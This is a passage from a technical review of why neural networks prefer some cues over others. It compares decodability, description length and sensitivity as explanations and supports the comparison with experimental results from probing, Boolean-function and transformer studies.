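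Kirichenko and colleagues repaired the networks using this previously unused information. They retrained only the last layer, on a small dataset in which the proxy no longer predicted the label. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that this repair works by reducing the weight on the units that carry the proxy. The repair does not always succeed. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proved that a simple linear network learns the intended cue well only if that cue is much less noisy than the proxy.

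A network can even hold information that was useless in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A small classifier could still read the tense of new sentences from one model's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from word vectors that had been trained before the task. In a related comparison, the classifier's accuracy was about 60% for models that started with random word vectors, where guessing would give 50%.

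Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether the outputs change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They repeatedly trained a linear classifier to read a property and deleted the directions it used, until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT identified the word at a given position about 94% of the time.

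| Property | Accuracy of reading it | BERT's accuracy without it | BERT's accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

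Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how easily they could read a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's performance. Six properties are too few to rule one out. But the phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that was easy to read yet apparently unnecessary for BERT's predictions at that layer. Deleting them did lower BERT's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points when the word to be predicted was hidden.

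The deletion method has its own weakness, because a model may still be using a property even when deleting it has no effect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) used the method on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It deleted information about the correct answer itself, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The models had probably stored the answer in several places, and the procedure missed some of them.

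The common mistake is to assume that a network uses whatever a researcher can decode from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, warns that decoding a cue accurately does not imply that the cue affects the network's behavior. The opposite mistake is also possible in principle, because a network could use a cue that no simple classifier can read. The 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. This kind of encryption is usually too slow to be practical, and there is no sign that networks do anything so extreme.

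### Does decodability cause reliance?

These cases count against using decodability after training as evidence of reliance. They count less against Hermann and Lampinen's prediction, which uses decodability before training and could be right even if trained networks contain a lot of unused information.

The timing matters because a network's use of a cue can make the cue easier to decode. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. They scored a feature as simple if a linear classifier could read it from early layers, and as important if it contributed a lot to the network's class scores. Important features tended to be simple at the end of training, but not after the first pass through the data. Over the rest of training, the most important features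 became readable at earlier and earlier layers. Some features had therefore become simple because the network relied on them, so measuring only the finished network can't show that it adopted them because they were simple.

Even when decodability is measured before training, its correlation with the cue a network adopts may not be causal. Lovering and colleagues wrote that they had not established that extractability causes a model to use a cue. In the bright-pixel experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, the preferred cue changed with the optimiser. The optimiser does not affect what a linear classifier can decode from an untrained network, so initial decodability cannot be the whole cause of the preference.

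Lovering and colleagues suggested testing this directly by making a cue more extractable with intermediate training and then seeing whether the model adopts it. Lampinen and colleagues did something close to the first step when they taught their networks the hard cue before introducing the easy one. The gap in variance narrowed, but the easy cue still dominated. If networks prepared in this way then chose the hard cue in a competition, that would support the decodability account, but it would not rule out learning speed as the cause, because the extra training would also have given the hard cue a head start.

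## The case for description length, and why it is seldom tested directly

The length of the shortest program for a rule seems a more objective measure of complexity than the number of straight pieces in a boundary, which depends on how the input represents the cue, or decodability, which depends on the network. Program length appears to depend only on the rule. According to the description-length account, a network that can fit its labels with either of two cues will adopt the one whose rule takes fewer bits to state. This is plausible because short rules fill a much larger share of a network's possible weight settings, so training is more likely to arrive at one. The results of several cue experiments fit this account, but nearly all of these experiments estimate a rule's length by training a network on it, so a rule counts as short if the network learns it easily.

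### Short rules fill more of parameter space

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied what a network computes when its weights are random. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits make 128 different inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

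Some functions appeared many times, whereas even ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. Every common function had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct chunks that a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the list. A list of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones needs only a few chunks, while a list of 128 coin flips needs many.

The pattern fits a bound from algorithmic information theory:

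$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, and $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$.

The argument for the bound starts with a short program that turns weights into a function by putting them into the network and running it on every input. Anyone with that program could work out the probability of every function and give the most probable functions the shortest code words. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would then need a code word of only about 10 bits, so a function without a short description must be rare.

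The converse does not follow, because a function can have a short description and still be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect most randomly drawn functions to lie close to the bound, but there can be exceptions. The theory also gives only the form that a bias must take if there is one. It does not prove that a network has any bias, so they had to sample real networks.

The link to competing cues comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a colour rule and a shape rule both fit every training label, and training selects among the functions that fit in proportion to their share of parameter space. The labels then favour neither rule, so the odds between them are the same as before training:

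$$\frac{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{colour})}{P(\text{shape})} \approx 2^{a(K_{\text{shape}}-K_{\text{colour}})}$$

If $a$ is 1 and both rules lie close to the bound, a colour rule that is 10 bits shorter than the other rule is about 1,000 times as likely.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias to test whether it affects what a network learns. They used ten-layer tanh networks on the same seven-bit functions and drew the starting weights from either a narrow or a wide distribution. Large weights make tanh networks compute more complex functions, as Teney and colleagues also found.

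The size of the bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. With the narrow distribution, the probability of each function fell with K at about the same rate, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With the wide distribution, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks nearly always computed one.

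Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those inputs. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit such a training set. The strongly biased networks typically settled on a function simpler than the true one, while the weakly biased networks settled on a more complex one. When the true function was simple, the weakly biased networks made far more errors on the remaining inputs. This is good evidence that the share of parameter space a function fills affects whether training finds it.

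It is less clear that training selects functions in exact proportion to that share. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network many times on 118 of the 128 inputs and compared each function's frequency among the trained networks with its estimated share. The two agreed closely, with some scatter, but much less well when they assumed smaller weights. They also had to use a version of SGD that concentrates on misclassified examples, because ordinary SGD often failed to fit the labels.

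Mingard and colleagues treat the optimiser's effects as a second-order correction to this account. That may be reasonable for explaining why networks generalise at all, but the choice between two cues can depend on that correction. In the bright-pixel experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD and Muon favoured different cues on the same images. A rule's share of parameter space does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot explain the difference.

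The sampling results also do not single out description length. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also fell as its smallest Boolean formula grew, as its zeros and ones became more evenly balanced, and as its output became more sensitive to changes in the input. These measures all correlate in random networks, so the experiment supports an account based on low sensitivity about as well as one based on short programs.

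### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

Scimeca and colleagues applied the parameter-space argument to cues in images. They drew triangles, squares and ellipses on a black background and varied their colour, scale, shape and orientation. They then trained a fully connected network, a residual network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on images in which all four cues predicted the label perfectly.

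All three networks followed colour almost completely. Only the residual network also made slight use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue.

Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue by training residual networks of different widths to report that cue alone. Their estimate was the number of parameters in the smallest network that made errors on fewer than 1% of its training images.

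| Cue | Order of preference | Parameters needed | Order by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The order of complexity matches the order of preference exactly, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. The differences in complexity are also large, since orientation needed more than 200 times as many parameters as colour.

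The last column comes from an attempt to measure how much of parameter space leads to each cue. Scimeca and colleagues took a network that followed one cue, moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction and trained it again on the ambiguous images. They measured the size of the cue's "basin of attraction" as the distance at which the retrained network no longer followed that cue. Networks moved far from a colour solution still ended up using colour, while networks moved a short distance from an orientation solution often switched to colour.

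Scimeca and colleagues also connected a colour-following network to an orientation-following one by a continuous path of weights, and every network on the path fit the training labels. Networks along most of the path followed colour, so colour solutions seem to be more abundant, as the parameter-space argument predicts. But shape had a larger basin than scale, even though scale was simpler and networks adopted it more often. The amount of parameter space therefore does not explain the preference for scale over shape.

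The number of parameters is also a problematic measure of complexity because it depends on the smallest network that *training* can fit to the labels. A smaller network might represent the same rule with weights that gradient descent does not find. The parameter count would then reflect how hard the rule is to learn, even if its description is short.

### Rules on which architectures disagree

If description length belongs to the rule alone, every network should have the same preferences. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, found that different architectures can prefer opposite rules. They trained networks that turn one sequence into another, using so few examples that several rules fit them:

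- **Count or memorise.** The only training example turns 40 copies of the letter a into 40 copies of b. A network could learn to output one b for each a, or to output 40 b's whatever the input.
- **Add or multiply.** The only example turns 10 a's into 20 b's. The rule could be to double the number, to add ten, or always to output 20.
- **Hierarchical or linear.** Four examples have the form aaaabaaaa → b. The answer could be the middle letter or the fifth letter.
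- **Compose or memorise.** Each of 40 symbols has its own output, and the word "thrice" before some of them triples it. The network could apply "thrice" to the remaining symbols or ignore it.

They trained each architecture 100 times and counted the runs that followed a rule perfectly on new inputs. They also labelled the new inputs according to each rule and measured the prequential code length of those labels. The table gives the results for the first task, with code lengths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Attention lets a network draw on individual items of the input while producing the output.

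| Network | Runs that counted | Runs that memorised | Code for counting | Code for memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 97.51 |
| LSTM with attention | 99% | 0% | 7.84 | 121.48 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | over 90% | over 592 | under 1.31 |
| Transformer | 0% | over 97% | over 113 | under 11.14 |

In the third task, the convolutional networks output the fifth letter in every run, while 69% of the transformers output the middle letter and none output the fifth. In the fourth task, after 36 examples with "thrice", 75% of the convolutional networks applied the word to the remaining symbols, while 82% of the transformers ignored it.

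Whenever most runs of an architecture followed one rule, that rule had the shorter code for that architecture. But program length cannot explain why LSTMs count and transformers memorise, because a program for counting has the same length whatever the network.

The second task shows the same problem within a single architecture. After seeing 10 a's become 20 b's, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add ten. After seeing 20 a's become 40 b's, 94% learned to double. Writing 20 in binary takes only one more bit than writing 10, so the lengths of the adding and doubling programs barely changed between the two cases. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that the networks avoid adding large numbers.

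Part of the match between code length and preference is also built into the method. The network first trains on the ambiguous examples, and its predictions then determine how many bits the first new label takes to encode. If the network already follows the counting rule, a label that fits that rule takes almost none. Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out that if Alice sends all the new labels in a single block, the code length is the trained network's loss on them. That loss is another measure of the network's reliance on the rule, so it can't independently predict that reliance. With smaller blocks, the code length also reflects how quickly the network learns the rest of the rule.

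### When more data changes the cue

Marty and colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring each cue's code length separately, before the cues compete. They then use these code lengths to predict how much data a network needs before it switches from one cue to another.

Their prediction comes from the two-part code. If a rule takes L bits to state and ℓ bits per training example to correct, the total for N examples is L + Nℓ. A rule that is cheap to state but often wrong gives the shorter total on a small dataset, and a rule that is costly to state but accurate gives the shorter total on a large one. The totals are equal at

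$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}$$

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to state and is right 75% of the time, so correcting its errors takes another 0.81 bits per example. A digit rule takes 1,600 bits to state but only 0.06 bits per example to correct. The crossover is at (1,600 − 100) / (0.81 − 0.06) = 2,000 examples.

| Training examples | Total for colour (bits) | Total for digit (bits) |
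|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 910 | 1,660 |
| 2,000 | 1,720 | 1,720 |
| 4,000 | 3,340 | 1,840 |

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label indicated whether the digit was at least 5. In one scenario, the digit always matched the label and the colour matched it about 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on the digit when trained on larger ones.

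In another scenario, more data moved the networks away from the intended cue. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit was right only 85% of the time. They also divided the images into two equal groups. Red meant 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so colour alone was useless. A watermark in the rightmost column of pixels identified the group, and a network that recognised it could interpret the colour and predict every label, including the flipped ones. Recognising the watermarks required memorising 50 random patterns for each group. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the digit, and with more data they switched to the watermark and colour together.

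Marty and colleagues repeated these experiments with different levels of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns. As the formula predicts, networks gave up colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to adopt the watermark when there were more patterns to memorise. The correlation between the predicted and observed crossovers was 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the networks switched gradually, using a mixture of cues near the crossover, while the formula predicts a sudden switch.

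This is the strongest quantitative result for any of the accounts so far, although it comes from small fully connected networks and one family of images. Larger tests would take a lot of compute, because estimating each code length requires many training runs.

In a competing-cue experiment where both cues fit every label, neither leaves any errors to correct, so the formula's denominator is zero and there is no crossover. The network should keep the cue with the shorter description however much data it gets. If one cue is right only 95% of the time, as in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. The network should then adopt the more accurate slabs once it has about 3.5 training examples for each extra bit needed to describe them. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the noisy linear coordinate, but the researchers did not measure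 code lengths, so it is unclear whether their result contradicts the formula.

### Why a code length is not a program length

Marty and colleagues estimate the number of bits needed to state a rule by taking the part of the prequential code length that does not encode the labels. On a graph of the loss per label, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. The crossover formula therefore predicts which cue a network will use from how quickly the same kind of network learns each cue by itself. This is a real prediction because the cues do not compete in the separate runs, but Marty and colleagues never measure the length of a program.

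"Quickly" here means from few examples, not in few training steps. Marty and colleagues train each network until its loss stops improving, so a cue that takes few examples but many steps to learn would still have a short code.

The code length plus the length of the training script does set an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that produces the labels, because Bob can recover them by running the script on Alice's message. A cue that a network learns quickly therefore has a short description, apart from the script. But a cue that it learns slowly may have an equally short description that training failed to find, as with counting in the convolutional network. A three-kilobyte script also adds 24,000 bits, far more than the difference in length between two simple rules.

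Measuring program length directly is difficult. Besides being impossible to compute in general, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_A(f) - K_B(f)| \le c$$

for every function $f$. The constant is about the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other. For a very long object, such as the text of an encyclopedia, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes little difference. But the rules in cue experiments are short. Suppose language A has a built-in command that finds the colour of an object, and language B has one that finds its shape. The colour rule might take 30 bits in A and 500 in B, and the shape rule 500 in A and 30 in B. Both languages are legitimate, and they rank the cues in opposite orders.

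A defender of the account could reply that the network determines the language in which description length is measured. Marty and colleagues say something close to this: how hard a rule is to learn depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have knowledge of the task built in. They also suggest that pre-training makes complex cues easier to learn. On this view, counting is simple for an LSTM and complex for a transformer, without contradiction. But then nobody can tell how simple a rule is for a network from how briefly a programmer could write it, and arguments that training favours a goal because it has short code depend on that inference.

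Lempel-Ziv complexity requires no training, but it needs a complete list of a function's outputs, which is feasible for 128 inputs but not for images. A compressor can also miss regularities. For example, a short program can calculate the digits of π, but a standard compressor finds no pattern in them. Valle Pérez and colleagues list as a condition of their method that the network does not mainly produce such outputs.

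### An estimate that needs no training

To test program length, researchers need an estimate that does not come from a learning curve. They can, for example, count the symbols in a grammar, or write each rule as code and compress it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) took the second approach with transformers that adapt to the examples in their input (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*).

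In one of their tasks, each urn contains eight types of ball in fixed proportions. A training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the transformer predicts the next ball. The number of urns in the training data ranged from 4 to 4,096. A transformer can do well with either of two strategies:

- **Memorising.** It stores the proportions of every training urn, works out which urns could have produced the sequence, and averages their proportions.
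- **Generalising.** It counts how often each type has appeared so far, adds one to each count, and predicts in proportion to the totals.

Memorising gives better predictions than generalising for the training urns but worse ones for new urns. With a moderate number of urns, the transformers behaved like the generalising strategy early in training and like the memorising strategy later.

Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each strategy as a Python program and removed the comments and extra spaces. They added any tables the program needed, compressed everything with each of four standard algorithms, and used the smallest result as the complexity K. The memorising program has to include the table of urns, so its complexity grows with the number of urns, while the generalising program stays the same length.

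They then modelled the odds of memorising over generalising after N training steps:

$$\log(\text{odds}) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}(\ell_G - \ell_M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

The subscripts M and G stand for memorising and generalising, and $\ell$ is the average loss of each strategy. The first term grows with training and favours the more accurate strategy, while the second favours the simpler one. If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, the odds are even at the crossover in Marty and colleagues' formula. The factor ln 2 only converts bits to nats.

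The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to be fitted to the transformers' behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and tested the model on the rest. It predicted the transformers' outputs well on both the fitted and the held-out combinations. Across the urn task and two others, the predicted odds, expressed as a probability, had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the strategy the transformer resembled. The model also correctly predicted that the time before memorising took over would grow faster than the number of urns.

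This test comes closer to testing program length directly than the cue experiments do. Fitting $\beta$ changes the size of the complexity penalty, but it cannot change which program is longer, and transformers adopted the longer program after the shorter one.

However, the penalty also depended on the network. The fitted $\beta$ fell as the transformer's layers became wider, although the Python code stayed the same. The choice of language also matters, because Wurgaft and colleagues left the standard library functions out of the compressed files, and they note that some of these functions may be easier for a transformer to implement than others.

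A more serious problem is that the experiment varied complexity mainly by adding urns. Each extra urn lengthens the program, but it also gives the transformer one more thing to learn. An account based on learning speed would therefore also predict that memorising appears later when there are more urns.

There is reason to doubt that the transformers were responding to the shortest program. The table for 4,096 urns contains 32,768 numbers, or about 130 kilobytes if each takes 32 bits. But a pseudorandom generator presumably produced those numbers, and its code and starting value would fit in a few kilobytes. A program could regenerate the table instead of storing it, so the true Kolmogorov complexity of memorising should hardly grow once the table is larger than the generator. Yet the time before the transformers memorised kept growing. The same is probably true of the random watermarks in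 Marty and colleagues' images.

This is unsurprising, because Valle Pérez and colleagues do not expect a network to predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator. A supporter of description length could restrict the account to programs that a network can discover through training, but identifying those programs would require first knowing what the network can learn.

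## The case for low sensitivity

According to the sensitivity account, a network that can fit its labels with either of two rules will adopt the less sensitive one, meaning the rule whose output changes less often when a single bit of the input flips. Researchers can measure a rule's sensitivity on short bit strings by flipping each bit in turn and checking whether the output changes. This requires neither a programming language nor a trained network, so it avoids the main problems with measuring description length. The evidence for the account is fairly strong for transformers that classify bit strings. But LSTMs behave differently, and in the most direct test of two competing rules, the less sensitive rule also fits the training data slightly better.

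### Counting flips

For a function $f$ of $n$ bits, let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the input $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. The average sensitivity is

$$s(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

The inner sum counts the flips that change the output for one input, and the outer sum averages this count over all $2^n$ inputs. A function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, as before, and the parity of $k$ of the bits has a sensitivity of $k$, because only flips of those $k$ bits change the output. Neither value depends on how many irrelevant bits the input contains. A random function has a sensitivity of about $n/2$.

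Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use an identity that shows what a low value means. If +1 and −1 stand for the two values of a bit, the parity of a set of bits is their product, and every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products. Then

$$s(f) = \sum_{P} \lambda_P^2\,|P|$$

where $|P|$ is the number of bits in a product and $\lambda_P$ is its weight. The squared weights add up to 1, so the sensitivity is a weighted average of the sizes of the products. A network biased towards low sensitivity therefore favours functions that it can build mostly from products of a few bits.

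### Transformers and LSTMs on strings of bits

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues first measured the sensitivity of networks with random weights. When they drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity. LSTMs were more sensitive, but less so than a random function. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity, and transformers were still less sensitive than LSTMs. If training selects functions roughly in proportion to their share of parameter space, trained transformers should also tend to have low sensitivity.

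To test this, they gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained transformers and LSTMs on them until the networks made no errors. There are about a trillion strings of that length, so an enormous number of functions fit the labels. Both networks computed more sensitive functions during training, but the transformers ended at a much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

Another experiment gave the networks 30,000 examples of a parity function. One version used all 40 bits and the other used only four of them.

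| Task | Sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | 4 | generalised well | fit the training set, about 50% on new strings |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | struggled even to fit the training set | generalised well |

Sensitivity correctly predicts that the parity of four particular bits is easier for transformers than the parity of the whole string, but for LSTMs the order is reversed. An LSTM reads one bit at a time, so it can compute the parity of the whole string by remembering only whether the number of ones so far is even. For four particular bits, it also has to keep track of its position. How hard a rule is for an LSTM may therefore depend more on how much the network has to remember than on how many single-bit flips change the output.

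Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers learn the four-bit parity. They also report two results that do not support their hypothesis. When the strings varied in length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on similar tasks. On two text sentiment datasets, the trained transformers were not consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs.

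### Why sensitive functions are fragile

Hahn and Rofin traced the bias to the transformer's architecture. An attention layer takes a weighted average over the positions in the input. If the output depends on all n bits, each bit contributes only about 1/n of that average, so flipping one bit makes a small difference that the network has to amplify enough to change the output. It can do so with very large weights or with *layer normalisation*, which divides a position's activations by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, this division greatly amplifies small differences.

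A slight change to the weights usually destroys this amplification by moving the standard deviation away from zero. A transformer that computes parity on long strings is therefore isolated in parameter space, and transformers with similar weights mostly compute much less sensitive functions. A transformer that copies one bit does not have this problem, because it can direct nearly all of its attention to that bit.

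Hahn and Rofin proved a version of this for transformers that are wide relative to their depth and output either +1 or −1. For sufficiently long inputs, even an arbitrarily small random change to the weights produces an average squared change in the output of at least about s(f)/n. For parity this ratio is 1, the same squared change as if every output collapsed to zero. For copying one bit it is 1/n, which approaches zero as the input grows. A network that computes parity therefore sits at a very sharp minimum of the loss. Gradient-based training tends to find flatter minima, which would explain the bias, but the theorem covers only the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes.

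Hahn and Rofin's experiments included something close to a competition between rules. They chose random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then had each transformer label all 1,024. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when the training set was small. So when the true function and a less sensitive one both fit the training examples, the network tended towards the less sensitive one. That function also had the flatter minimum. When Hahn and Rofin trained new transformers on complete tables of both functions, small random changes to the weights altered the outputs less for the function that the first transformer had produced.

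The transformer's solution for parity was no longer fragile when it could write down intermediate results, outputting the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays small however long the string is. The minimum remained flat even for strings of about 300 bits. A rule that is hard for a transformer to compute in one step can therefore be easy to compute in many, so the rule's sensitivity does not determine how hard it is.

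### A trap for transformers

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, designed the most direct test of the account. To get two rules that fit the training data almost equally well but differ greatly in sensitivity, they added noise to the inputs. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit with some probability and gave the network the noisy string with the original label. The rule that best predicts these labels from the noisy strings can differ from the *target function* that produced them.

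They first tried this with 3,200 random functions that depended on only a few of the input bits. The transformers predicted the noisy data nearly as well as possible but often failed to learn the target. They did worse when the target was much more sensitive than the best rule for noisy data. But in those cases the best rule also tended to have a larger advantage in accuracy, so it was unclear which difference mattered.

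Peters and colleagues therefore searched for a function that would make the difference in accuracy small. They chose one that depends on eight bits and outputs 1 if exactly three or four of them are ones. Each bit flips with probability 0.2. At this noise level, the most accurate rule, which they call the *trap*, outputs 1 for two, three or four ones. The last column of the table gives the expected share of noisy strings whose label is 1.

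| Ones in the noisy string | Target outputs | Trap outputs | Labels equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 42% |

The two rules disagree only on strings with exactly two ones, where the labels are split almost evenly. On noisy data, the target is right 62.0% of the time and the trap 62.4%. But the target's sensitivity is 3.5, while the trap's is 2.625. The rules are similar on two of the other measures. They have the same number of straight pieces, because both need two cuts along the count of ones, and changing one number in a program for one rule gives a program for the other.

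The transformers learned the trap rule rather than the target rule. The LSTMs memorised their training data and learned neither rule, so they do not provide a useful comparison. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformers' loss that rewarded sensitivity. This let the transformers learn the target rule, but only when the term's weight was within a narrow range.

The sensitivity account predicts this, but there is a simpler explanation. The trap is slightly more accurate on the noisy data, so a network with no preference for low sensitivity would also learn the trap if it minimised its loss well enough. The experiment with the added term does not rule this out, because a term that rewards sensitivity would favour the target whatever had led the transformers to the trap.

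The other experiments in the paper also fit the simpler explanation. When the target was the parity of four bits, or the majority of an odd number of bits, it was also the best rule for noisy data, and transformers could learn it. They learned parity from noisy strings more often than LSTMs did, even though no function of four bits is more sensitive than parity. When the target was the majority of four bits and the noise was heavy, a different rule was much more accurate, and no transformer came close to learning the target, even with the added term.

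A small change to the design would help decide between the explanations. If each bit flipped with a probability of about 0.176, the two rules would be equally accurate on noisy strings, and with less noise the target would be slightly more accurate. If transformers still converged on the trap at, say, 0.17, loss minimisation alone could not easily explain that result.

### Sensitivity in images and text

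Pixels and words cannot be flipped like bits, so Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, add random noise to each patch of an image, or to the vector representing each token of a text, one at a time. Sensitivity is the share of these changes that alter the network's prediction.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.083 (ResNet-18), 0.083 (ConvMixer), 0.367 (DenseNet-121) |
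| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNext) |
| Pairs of sentences (MRPC) | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| Pairs of questions (QQP) | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The transformers were less sensitive in every comparison, though the gap was much smaller for the large pre-trained image networks. ConvMixer divides images into patches as a vision transformer does, so patches alone do not explain the difference.

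These figures describe whole networks and do not show which cue a network relies on. To predict that, researchers would have to measure each cue's sensitivity separately. In the images that Scimeca and colleagues used, for example, colour would probably have low sensitivity, because noise on one patch leaves the object's colour visible in the others. But the fully connected and residual networks also followed colour, so low sensitivity would not show that a bias specific to transformers was responsible.

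Vasudeva and colleagues ran one competition between cues, using a transformer with a single attention layer and artificial lists of tokens. One cue was a marker token that differed between the two labels. For the other cue, many types of token each belonged to one label, and the correct label was the one with more tokens in the list. Both cues predicted every training label.

In the first setting, the marker appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2. Replacing a single token at random never changed the marker rule's output, but it changed the vote rule's output 29% of the time. In the second setting, the marker appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5. A random replacement changed the marker rule's output 3% of the time and never changed the vote rule's.

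For the conflict test, they replaced the markers with those of the opposite label. Accuracy fell to zero in the first setting and stayed high in the second, so the network followed the less sensitive cue both times. This counts against the idea that transformers favour rules that depend on few tokens, because the marker rule depends on few tokens in both settings.

However, the less sensitive cue also gave the stronger training signal. One measure of signal strength is the difference between the two labels in the average count of each type of token. This difference is 12 times as large for the marker as for the vote in the first setting, but only about 0.64 times as large in the second. Early training is likely to favour the cue with the larger difference, so an account based on learning speed would probably predict the same two results.

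The choice of noise is a further difficulty, because a cue may survive weak noise but not strong noise. Vasudeva and colleagues used different strengths for different datasets. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* proposes disturbing all the inputs at once and measuring how well the outputs before and after agree. It also reports that, in texts of 256 tokens, only about 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence on the output of the language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. A standard theorem that bounds the number of influential inputs using sensitivity gave an upper bound of 1,024, four times the number of tokens in the text. Average sensitivity therefore gives little information about whether a model relies on a few tokens or many.

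Like the earlier measures, sensitivity also cannot explain why the optimiser changed the preferred cue in the bright-pixel experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues.

### The function that should be unlearnable

An average can hide large differences between inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore counted how many strings have a sensitivity of 0, how many have 1, and so on. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

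$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 once the string length N is large enough, where D is the network's width and L is its number of layers. Functions with fewer such strings take up none of the volume of parameter space, so random weights almost never compute them.

This bias does not merely reflect which functions are most common. A function chosen uniformly at random has at least one string of sensitivity 0 only about 63% of the time.

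Surprisingly, the result also applies to FIRST, the function that copies the first bit. Flipping that bit always changes the output and flipping any other bit never does, so every string has a sensitivity of exactly 1. The proof therefore predicts that transformers cannot learn FIRST, like parity, for sufficiently long inputs. It does not rule out majority, which has many strings of sensitivity 0, even though average sensitivity would rank majority as harder than FIRST.

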